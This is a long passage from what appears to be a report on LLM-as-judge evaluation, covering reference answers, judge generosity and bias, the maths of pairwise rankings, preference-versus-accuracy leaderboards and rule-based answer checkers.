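The clearest evidence on what separates a good verdict from a bad one comes from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025). Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions for a benchmark called BFF-Bench, spending about an hour on each. One question concerns telephones leased for two years from April 2023, with $3,000 due at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The expense for 2023 is $7,875, nine months' share of the total, rather than the $3,000 paid that year. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had six language models answer all 200.

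That made 1,200 answers. People who could see a correct solution graded each answer three times, independently, and an answer counted as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The team set aside the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models also served as judges, so the team could check, for each question, whether a judge would have known the answer.

The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human graders when the judge had to pick the correct answer from a discriminative pair. Guessing would give a kappa of 0.

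| Judge | Did the judge answer the question correctly itself? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
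| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

When GPT-4o graded with its own answers as references, it agreed closely with the experts on questions it could answer (kappa 0.86) and hardly at all on questions it could not (0.16). Expert references raised its kappa on the second group to 0.83, so the low agreement was probably due to the lack of a correct solution, rather than to those answers being harder to grade.

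These figures also show the limits of a remedy that Zheng and colleagues tried in 2023, in which the judge refers to its own solution while grading. In the newer data, this helped every judge on questions the judge could answer. On questions it couldn't answer, the remedy made no difference or made its grading slightly worse, presumably because the judge was comparing every answer with a wrong solution.

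Expert references also helped more than a better judge did. With an expert's solution, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached 0.63 on questions it could not answer, about twice the 0.30 that GPT-4o reached without one. An expert can also check a model's solution instead of writing one. Checking should take much less than an hour. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers once people had confirmed them, and 0.46 with no reference.

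Someone still has to check the reference answers, however. MT-Bench uses GPT-4's solutions as references for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 they used and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. A faulty reference can be worse than none. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) also reports that judges often fail to follow a reference that contradicts the answer they would give without it.

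All these judges date from 2024, and current models could answer many more of the BFF-Bench questions, but the problem remains for harder questions. New benchmarks are hard by design, so a judge is least likely to be able to answer the questions that matter most.

### What a generous judge does to a score

A judge that cannot tell whether an answer is right tends to accept it. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they gave wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some set-ups, and where human gradings were available for comparison, most of the reversals were improvements. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, and that they miss small errors in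 solutions that are otherwise right.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a candidate model gets 20 of 100 questions right. The judge accepts 18 of the 20 right answers and 32 of the 80 wrong ones. The model's reported score is therefore 50%, although its true accuracy is 20%, and only 18 of the 50 accepted answers (36%) are right.

If p is the candidate's true accuracy, the reported score is 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.5p.

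| True accuracy | Reported score | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5% | 11% |
| 20% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 65% | 69% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 98% |

This judge's scores are most misleading for weak models. When a model is right 80% of the time, the judge's two kinds of error cancel out, and above that the score is too low. The judge also halves every difference between models, so models that are right 20% and 30% of the time score 50% and 55%. It still ranks them correctly, provided its error rates are the same for both.

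An evaluator who knows the two acceptance rates can calculate the true accuracy by subtracting 0.4 from the reported score and dividing by 0.5. Estimating those rates requires a sample of answers that experts have marked, and the result is sensitive to errors in them. If the judge accepts 45% of wrong answers instead of 40%, a reported score of 50% corresponds to a true accuracy of 11%, not 20%.

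How often a judge accepts wrong answers also depends on which model wrote them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) had 37 open models mark one another's answers on nine benchmarks as correct or incorrect. The more closely a candidate's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more of its wrong answers the judge accepted, because judges have trouble recognizing mistakes they would make themselves. Judges that were good at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so the result may not hold to the same degree for the largest current judges.

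Even a judge this unreliable can be useful as a filter, though its scores are badly wrong. If a system keeps generating answers until the judge accepts one, its accuracy will approach the share of accepted answers that are right. In the example, that share is 36%, compared with 20% accuracy without the judge. Lu and colleagues call this difference the verifier gain, and in their experiments it predicted fairly well how much a system improved after ten attempts.

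### Code that looks right

The acceptance rates in the example are close to real ones. In *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had judges assess human-written solutions to beginners' contest problems without tests or a reference. Half of the solutions were correct. GPT-4o accepted 89.5% of the correct C++ programs and 41.6% of the wrong ones.

The team then changed the programs without altering what the code does. They added a comment at the top saying "correct code" or describing the author's expertise, replaced variable names with random strings of letters, inserted unused functions, or added comments that misdescribe the task. These changes affected the judgments of every model they tested. With "correct code" at the top, GPT-4o accepted 49% of the wrong Python programs, up from 37%. Misleading comments cut its acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5%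 to 59.8%. Telling the judges to write test cases before deciding did not fix the problem.

This reflects a change in how readily the judge accepts code more than a loss of ability to tell good code from bad. The misleading comments also made GPT-4o reject more of the wrong Java programs, 78.5% instead of 63.3%, so its accuracy across right and wrong programs fell by only about six points. For "correct code" in Python, the overall loss was about two points. The change in readiness matters mainly because models comment their code differently. Some comment confidently and others barely comment at all, so part of the difference between their scores could come from that habit.

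Moon and colleagues used judges that are now old, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues report that all 26 of their judges, including reasoning models, were sensitive to variable names, misleading comments and the order of the answers. Deleting comments before judging is an obvious defence, and it seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In the 2025 version, it lowered the average accuracy of twelve judges from 70.3% to 69.3%.

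### Is checking easier than solving?

People who rely on LLM judges often assume that checking an answer is easier than finding one. This is true for some tasks. Filling in a hard Sudoku can take an hour, while checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and box.

Lu and colleagues found that the advantage depends on the task. Judges did well relative to solvers, and filtered answers usefully, on Sudoku, 3SAT logic puzzles, and school and competition mathematics. They did less well on science questions, general knowledge and common sense, because someone who doesn't know a fact can't check it either. They also had little advantage on multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Lu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product. There is a shortcut, which is to multiply both sides by a random list of numbers and compare the results, but it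 helps only if the judge uses it and gets the arithmetic right.

Tan and colleagues compared how well models solve the JudgeBench questions with how well they judge answers to them. Overall, the two scores were close for most models, with GPT-4o at 54.6% as a solver and 56.6% as a judge. However, models scored higher at solving in some categories and higher at judging in others.

| Model | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
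|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

All four models in the comparison solved coding problems better than they judged them, although there were only 42 coding pairs, so each pair changes a score by more than two percentage points. One reason to expect this result is that a programmer needs only one method that works, whereas someone checking a program by reading it has to imagine the unusual input on which it fails. Running the tests avoids this difficulty.

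*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* goes further and reports that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. This should not happen on questions with a single short answer, because a model that solves 80% of them could work out its own answer independently and accept the candidate's only if the two match. It would then accept about 80% of right answers and reject at least 80% of wrong ones. A judge that does worse is failing to use an ability it has, most likely because the candidate's answer has misled it. The same paper found that explicit grading criteria improved the judges' accuracy.

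*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that require written-out solutions, gives a more hopeful result. Human annotators marked every step of solutions by three models, and each model then checked its own steps. On almost every problem, a model judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because if a model simply approved every step, the two shares would be equal. The result shows that the models caught some of their errors without too many false alarms, but not that they caught most of their errors.

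Task difficulty can also matter more than the choice of judge. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) contains 3,808 tasks in which a model has to call software tools in a suitable order, and a program checks the results. It compares the program's verdicts with those of six LLM judges, from a 20-billion-parameter model to the strongest available. As the tasks became harder, the judges' agreement with the program fell 1.5 times as fast when they weren't shown the correct solution as when they were. On the hardest tasks, each of the six judges agreed with the program between 77% and 82% of the time when not shown the solution.

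## When wrong verdicts still give the right ranking

A judge can get some verdicts wrong and still rank two models correctly, provided its mistakes hurt both models equally. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested how far this holds. They ranked models by pairwise comparison on five benchmarks with answer keys, hid the keys from the judge, and then used them to check the rankings.

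### Five benchmarks with the answers hidden

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. GSM8K consists of school word problems, BIG-Bench Hard is a mixture of reasoning tasks, and SimpleQA asks for short facts. Remeli and Hardt removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out answers whose style might sway a judge. Between 10 and 27 models answered each benchmark's questions, drawn from a pool ranging from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B to Claude Opus 4.

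The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Given a question and two answers, it picked the answer it was more confident was correct. A Bradley–Terry fit turned these verdicts into a ranking. For comparison, the same judge graded each answer separately as correct or incorrect. It had no reference answer in either case. The last two columns below give the share of model pairs that each method put in the wrong order. A random ranking would get about 50% of pairs wrong.

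| Benchmark | Models | Comparisons | Wrong order, by comparison | Wrong order, by direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 30,000 | 6% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 5,000 | 9% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 27 | 100,000 | 7% | 4.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 115,000 | 8% | 5% |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 10,000 | 20% | 38.2% |

The rank correlation between the comparison ranking and true accuracy was above 0.9 on the first four benchmarks but not on SimpleQA, although the abstract reports that figure for all five. Direct grading did slightly better than comparison on the first four, so with a competent judge, pairwise comparison can adequately replace grading but doesn't improve on it.

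The task was easier than ranking a real leaderboard because the models differed greatly in ability and the prompt asked about correctness, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for whichever answer they like better. Remeli and Hardt also dropped models within one percentage point of another model. When they put these models back on GSM8K, increasing the number of models from 27 to 41, Kendall's tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

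### A judge that knows almost none of the answers

SimpleQA is the most interesting case because gpt-oss-20b can answer only 4.9% of its questions. As a judge, it still put 44 of the 55 model pairs in the right order when it compared answers, and 34 when it graded them directly. Remeli and Hardt repeated the test with four other judges.

| Judge | Its own accuracy on SimpleQA | Wrong order, by comparison | Wrong order, by direct grading |
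|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gemma-3-27b | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |

Comparison beat direct grading for three of the four weak judges, and Remeli and Hardt conclude that it is the safer choice when the judge's quality is unknown. The table supports a weaker claim. With phi-4, a small Microsoft model, comparison ranked the models only slightly better than a random order would. Direct grading did worse than a random order, mainly because phi-4 marked 77% of "I don't know" replies as incorrect. This lowered the ranking of the Claude models, which often declined to answer, while the true ranking counted only the questions a model attempted. The pairwise test excluded pairs with a declined question, which may explain some of its advantage.

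The exception, Google's gemma-3-27b, marked answers badly but ranked the models well. It accepted 91.3% of the attempted answers, although even the best model was right only about half the time. But it rejected between 7.6% and 21.6% of answers from the three least accurate models, and only 1.2% to 2.2% from the three most accurate. A judge can therefore be wrong about nearly every bad answer and still rank the models well, provided it is wrong slightly less often about the worse models.

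### Why the errors cancel

A short calculation shows when a ranking survives bad verdicts. Model A answers a share a of the questions correctly and model B a share b, and for now their errors are independent. Each question then produces one of three kinds of pair:

- only A is right, with probability a(1 − b)
- only B is right, with probability b(1 − a)
- both are right or both are wrong, with probability N = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

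In a discriminative pair, where exactly one answer is correct, the judge picks the correct answer with probability q. In the remaining pairs correctness gives it nothing to go on, and A wins with probability 1/2 + s. Here s is A's style advantage, which is negative if the judge prefers B's way of writing. A's overall win rate is the sum of the three cases:

q·a(1 − b) + (1 − q)·b(1 − a) + (1/2 + s)·N

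The difference between the first two probabilities, a(1 − b) − b(1 − a), is just a − b, and all three probabilities add up to 1. The sum therefore simplifies to:

A's win rate = 1/2 + (q − 1/2)(a − b) + sN

If neither model has a style advantage, the last term is zero, and A wins more than half the time whenever it is more accurate and q is above one half. A poor judge only moves the win rate closer to 50%. A judge that can't answer most of the questions itself can therefore still rank models, since it needs only a slight tendency to rate correct answers as more plausible.

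Suppose a = 0.60, b = 0.50 and s = −0.04, so that A is the better model but wins only 46% of the pairs where correctness cannot decide. These pairs make up half of the total (N = 0.50), so style lowers A's overall win rate by two percentage points.

| Judge's accuracy on discriminative pairs (q) | Gain from accuracy | Loss from style | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | +1.5 points | −2 points | 49.5% |
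| 0.70 | +2 points | −2 points | 50% |
| 0.90 | +4 points | −2 points | 52% |

The judge with q = 0.65 ranks the worse model first, and more comparisons will only make that wrong result look more certain. The judge with q = 0.90 ranks the models correctly but gives A a win rate of only 52%, which takes about 6,600 comparisons to detect reliably under the sample-size formula Lee uses. A perfect judge with no style preference would give A a 55% win rate, which takes about 1,050 comparisons.

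The share of pairs that only A gets right minus the share that only B gets right equals a − b, whether or not the two models' errors are independent. Overlap between their errors changes only N. Models tend to fail on the same hard questions, which makes N larger and gives style more influence. In Remeli and Hardt's data, about 58% of all comparisons were non-discriminative, and the shares implied by their figures for individual benchmarks are higher, between 63% and 74%.

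Style affects the win rate most when both models are nearly always right, as leading models now are on many tests. If A scores 98% and B 96%, N is 0.94. A's higher accuracy then adds at most one percentage point to its win rate, and the same small style disadvantage subtracts almost four, so A's win rate is 47% even with a perfect judge.

### Pairs with no right choice

Style can also help the better model. When Remeli and Hardt kept only the non-discriminative pairs, where both answers were right or both were wrong, average tau was still 0.68, down from 0.80, so more accurate models tended to win even on these pairs. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family barely changed the rankings, so those factors explain little of this tendency.

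One cause is a fault called echo. Some models continue after their final answer, repeating it or inventing further questions and answering those too. An LLM classified 65% of the answers to BIG-Bench Hard as having echo. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and 97.8% for Qwen3 0.6B.

One experiment tested whether echo itself makes a judge less likely to choose an answer. It used pairs of answers without the fault and appended the question and answer three more times to one answer in each pair. Over 500 pairs, the judge, o3, chose answer A 65% of the time in the original version, 29% when A had the repeats and 81% when B had them. In the 108 pairs where exactly one answer was correct, moving the repeats from one answer to the other changed its choices by only 7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Echo seems to influence a capable judge only when correctness doesn't decide between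 the answers.

This is reassuring about o3 but less so about leaderboards. Echo is a fault of weak or barely trained models, so it helps a judge tell Qwen3 0.6B from GPT-4o. It probably won't help the judge compare two well-trained assistants that both end their responses at the right point.

### Picking the better model when its answer is wrong

Earlier work on mathematics shows that a judge's chance of spotting the correct answer depends on which model wrote it, but the formula uses a single q for all models. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, had eight open models answer questions from three mathematics datasets and judge one another's answers. When exactly one of two answers was correct, Llama 3.1 70B found it 78% of the time on GSM8K, 72% on competition problems and 66% on multiple-choice algebra.

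The judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model in the pair gave the correct answer, which those averages don't show. Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model was correct, but was often below 20% when the weaker model was. So the judges usually chose the stronger model's answer, whether or not it was correct.

This bias makes the ranking clearer. Suppose again that A is right 60% of the time and B 50%, and that out of 100 questions, only A is right on 30 and only B is right on 20. A judge that favours A picks A on 27 of the 30 and picks B on only 8 of the 20. It gives the wrong verdict on 15 of these 50 questions, 12 of them against B. A therefore wins 39 to 11, while a perfect judge would have A winning 30 to 20.

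The larger judges consistently preferred the more accurate model of a pair, and the judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of pairs. The same judges were of little use for picking individual answers. Always submitting the judge's chosen answer scored on average only 0.3 percentage points higher than the better of the two models alone when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, and 0.9 points higher when Qwen 2.5 14B was. Having the judge solve the problem too and taking a majority vote of the three answers worked at least as well on average. Stephan and colleagues therefore recommend using LLM judges to choose between models but advise against relying on their individual verdicts.

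They also trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from word choice or from sequences of parts of speech, and these were right 70% to 75% of the time. Strong models have a recognisable style and are usually right, so a classifier that recognises the style would predict even a careful judge's verdicts fairly well. The researchers therefore go beyond the evidence when they take this accuracy as a sign that judges largely ignore the reasoning. The result does imply that the ranking depends on style and ability going together, and a developer could break that link by training a weak model to write like a strong one.

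### What a win rate cannot show

With a perfect judge and no style advantage, A's win rate is 1/2 + (a − b)/2. It depends only on the difference between the accuracies a and b, so very different pairs of models can produce the same win rate.

| A's accuracy | B's accuracy | A's win rate | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 55% | 0.2% | 86.2% |
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 30% | 20% |
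| 98% | 88% | 55% | 86.2% | 0.2% |

The models in the top row are useless for the task and those in the bottom row are good at it, but a leaderboard would show the same gap of about 35 Elo points in both rows. The share of questions that don't separate the two models is also the same, at 86.4%.

Chatbot Arena does collect some of the missing information. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analyses a set of 128,317 votes from 2024 and 2025, in which 15% of voters said that both answers were bad. But the usual rating method counts such a vote as half a win for each model, the same as a tie between two good answers, so the ratings don't distinguish the two cases.

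This helps explain how the same models could score well on preference tests and near zero on hard benchmarks. On SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 1.31% and GPT-3.5 scored 0.17%. A perfect judge comparing their patches would have correctly ranked GPT-4 first, with a win rate of 50.6%, but that result would not have shown that both models nearly always failed. GPT-4's lead looked large in preference tests because the prompts were much easier than SWE-bench tasks.

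A model can rank first on a leaderboard even when every model does badly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) estimates scores on the current set of tests from MathArena, a platform that evaluates models on mathematics, at 17.6% for o4-mini, the best model of May 2025, and 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, the current leader.

An evaluator can recover the level of accuracy by including a model whose accuracy they already know. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports scores of 1.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 97.5% for Gemini 3 Pro on the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. A perfect judge would give Gemini a 98% win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is possible only if Gemini is almost always right and GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never is. With an imperfect judge, the evaluator would also need estimates of q and s.

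### Preference and accuracy in real models

Remeli and Hardt used the same questions for both rankings. A preference leaderboard and an accuracy benchmark use different questions, so it is harder for their rankings to agree, and the results vary widely.

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents six days each to turn the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. People then compared the ten assistants without knowing which was which, and the team also ran the assistants on 20 benchmarks. The main accuracy measure was how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own assistant each one had closed, taking the median over 12 benchmarks. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings.

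| Benchmark | What it contains | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat prompts, scored by an LLM judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat prompts, scored by an LLM judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

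With only ten models, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be chance, so the team found no relation between mathematics scores and votes. The results don't show that people dislike models that are good at mathematics. One case partly explains the results. The assistant trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the best AIME score, 66.7%, but came eighth with the voters. It reasoned at great length, the site hid this reasoning, and 8.6% of its replies reached the length limit and were cut off. People mostly preferred full answers, and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes.

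The accuracy scores were also flawed. The assistant trained by Step 5 Preview scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because 1,504 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the marking program looks for. When such a score conflicts with human ratings, the ratings may be the better measure of the model's knowledge.

Among the leading commercial models the agreement is weaker. *LivingArena* (2026), which proposes that models test one another, also lists their MMLU-Pro scores and their Chatbot Arena scores from June 10, 2026. These four appear in both lists:

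| Model | MMLU-Pro | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.2% | 1474 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.8% | 1492 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4% | 1498 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 1457 |

The top three models are in opposite order on MMLU-Pro and Chatbot Arena, but the differences are small on both. GPT-5.5's 1.8-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on MMLU-Pro would give it a win rate of 50.9% with a perfect judge, and Claude's 24-point lead on Chatbot Arena corresponds to a win rate of 53%. With margins this small, a slight difference in style is enough to reverse the order. The Arena scores may also be biased in another way, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few developers had tested many private variants there and published only the best.

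*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest agreement, across a much larger set of open models. Among those with at least 70 billion parameters, the rank correlation between average benchmark accuracy and preference was between 0.04 and 0.20. Reward models, not people, scored the models' answers to a single set of instruction-following prompts, and two reward models trained to judge the same quality could give quite different results. Giving some benchmark questions more weight than others raised the correlation to as much as 0.71, even for large models that weren't used to set the weights. Accuracy benchmarks thus contained a good deal of information about these preferences that was lost in a plain average.

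### What voters reward

Fradkin and colleagues used a large set of Arena votes to estimate how accuracy, length and other features of an answer affect voters' choices. An LLM judge, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. Accuracy had the largest effect, but mostly at the low end of the scale. Between two otherwise similar answers, a typical voter would choose one scored 7 over one scored 3 in 73% of cases, but one scored 10 over one scored 7 in only 57%. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar one would win 60% of the time.

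Voters punish bad errors and largely overlook small ones, so their votes are better for comparing weak models than strong ones. However, this estimate depends on the judge, GLM 5.2, which had no reference answers. If it marks as correct the same wrong answers that voters find plausible, the study will overstate how much voters favor correct answers.

They also found that differences between models account for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores. The other 91% is variation among answers from the same model. A single vote is therefore weak evidence of which model is better, but thousands of votes together can be strong evidence.

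No single ranking suits every user. They estimate that 53% of users would be better off with a model other than the one that best suits the average user. When they simulated a service that always gave each user the answer they would like most, the models it chose had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for always using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### One general ability?

Rankings from such different methods may agree because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most things. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. One benchmark was GDPval, a set of professional tasks scored by Elo rating instead of accuracy. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and a single underlying factor accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. The corresponding share was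 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

A fairer standard for preference leaderboards is how well accuracy tests agree with one another. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection is 0.73. In the study of the ten assistants, the correlation between human ratings and benchmark progress was also 0.73, so people's votes agreed with the accuracy tests about as well as two such tests usually agree.

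Some of this agreement comes from progress over time. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, so any two tests that include both will correlate, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates its figures. Zhu found that release date explains about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing its influence lowered the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than twice as large. The ten assistants all came from the same base model and the same week, so their 0.73 is more impressive than the same figure from a leaderboard that spans several years.

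A single factor also misses real differences between models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at 73.3% on SWE-bench and 71.0% on GPQA, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 63.8% and 84.0%, so the better choice depends on whether a buyer needs programming or science. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. It also found that two models only six points apart on Chatbot Arena had very different strengths. The number of factors depends partly on the statistical rule for keeping them, and Zhu's stricter rule keeps one.

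Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a weak second factor that combines skill at carrying out tasks on a computer with poor results in vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The post offers two explanations for the general factor. One deep ability may improve everything at once, or developers may be working on every skill at once because customers want them all. Past scores look much the same in both cases. But if the general factor comes from developers working on every skill, the other scores may not rise when a developer concentrates on one goal.

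The second round of the *RSI Arena* experiment was a small test of this. The agents received the votes on their own assistants and had three more days to improve the assistants. Eight of the ten assistants moved closer to NVIDIA's in human ratings corrected for length and formatting, while median benchmark progress rose by only two points. Huang and colleagues found no relation between an assistant's gains in human ratings and on the benchmarks (rank correlation −0.19).

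## Grading against a reference answer

A ranking doesn't show how often a model is right. To find that out, an evaluator has to mark each answer, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. Even for the counting problem, where the correct answer is 130, a program has to find the answer in the reply and recognise it in whatever form the model wrote it.

### From a reply to a mark

A typical reply contains several paragraphs of working, but the answer key is only a few characters long, so most prompts ask the model to put its final answer in a box, using a command from LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes a marking procedure for MATH, a large set of competition problems, in which a program takes the contents of the last box. If there is no box, the program looks for a phrase like "the final answer is". It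 does not fall back on the last number in the reply, because a number in the working can match the key by coincidence. With that fallback, a reply to the counting problem that ran out of space while testing 130 as a guess would be marked correct.

The program then normalises both answers by rewriting them in a standard form. It removes units, currency signs and the commas in long numbers, and writes fractions and roots in one consistent way. If the two texts match, the program marks the answer correct. If they differ but both are numbers, it accepts a difference of up to one millionth. If neither check succeeds, it uses symbolic algebra to subtract one expression from the other and accepts the answer if the result simplifies to zero. Each symbolic check has a five-second limit because some expressions take a very long time to simplify.

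An LLM judge that has the reference answer can instead do all of the grading without having to solve the problem. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) prompts the judge to state the reference, state the final answer it found in the reply, and decide whether the two are mathematically equivalent.

Suppose the reference is 1/2 and four models write the same value in different ways.

| Final answer in the reply | Comparing the text | Symbolic algebra | LLM judge with the reference |
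|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Accepts | Accepts | Should accept |
| 0.5 | Rejects | Accepts | Should accept |
| 50% | Rejects | Depends on how the program treats the percent sign | Should accept |
| one half | Rejects | Rejects, because it cannot read words as a formula | Should accept |

Percent signs need the most care when a program cleans up answers before comparing them. If the reference answer is 0.5, a program that deletes the percent sign will reject 50%, which is right, and accept 0.5%, which is wrong.

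Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four common checkers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning. Math-Verify, a widely used library, accepted all 20 answers with a percent sign in its default setting and none of them in its setting for plain expressions. Both settings rejected the fraction 1/2 when a full stop followed it.

Overall, the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. The study scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it is meant to handle, so the inputs differed, although Xin describes them as identical. A fairer comparison is between the two Math-Verify settings, which disagreed on 49.9% of the same answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the default setting's failures. Real models produce these variants less often than the test did, so the effect on a benchmark score would be smaller.

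One of the four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It allowed any number within 0.01% of the key, so it accepted every answer that was off by one if the key was at least 10,000, and none if the key was smaller. If the key is 12,870, for example, this checker accepts 12,871. That tolerance makes sense for a physical measurement but not for a counting problem.

### How often checkers are wrong

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on a reasoning model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct answers. They rejected 22% on one of the harder datasets and more than 40% on general science questions. The study used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct,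 and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93).

The checkers also rejected more right answers from strong models than from weak ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems that only strong models can solve and whose answers the rules handle badly.

LLM checkers more often err by accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers, including one that measured both kinds on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. The first two columns below give that study's error rates, and the last two show the scores that would result for two imaginary models.

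| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Score of a model that is right 50% of the time | Score of a model that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 10.4% | 0% | 44.8% | 80.6% |
| LLM | 16.2% | 33.6% | 58.7% | 78.8% |

The rule-based checker scores both models too low but preserves most of the 40-point gap between them. The LLM checker halves the gap.

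A capable LLM can do much better than this. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, given the reference answer, on 114 cases constructed from MATH-500. The model accepted all 48 right answers, whatever their notation, and rejected all but one of the 66 wrong or missing answers. The one it wrongly accepted was blank. Across this set and a similar one from the AIME competition, it accepted 3 of 60 blank answers, which a one-line rule would prevent. Real replies are messier, so its error rate on them is probably higher.

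Because rules almost never accept a wrong answer, an evaluator can run them first and send only the rejected answers to an LLM. Huang and colleagues found that this accepted about three percentage points more of the right answers, and over 98% of accepted answers were still right. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which used checkers to train models, found that a strong LLM checker mattered most when answers were hard to compare by rule.

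A second look at rejected answers also helps more when the model is strong, because more of those answers are right. Suppose a checker rejects every wrong answer and 10% of right ones. If a model is right 80% of the time, the checker rejects 28 of every 100 answers, and 8 of those 28 (29%) are right. If the model is right 97% of the time, about three-quarters of the rejected answers are right. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 real rejections in which 38.5% of the rejected answers were right.

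### What the options give away

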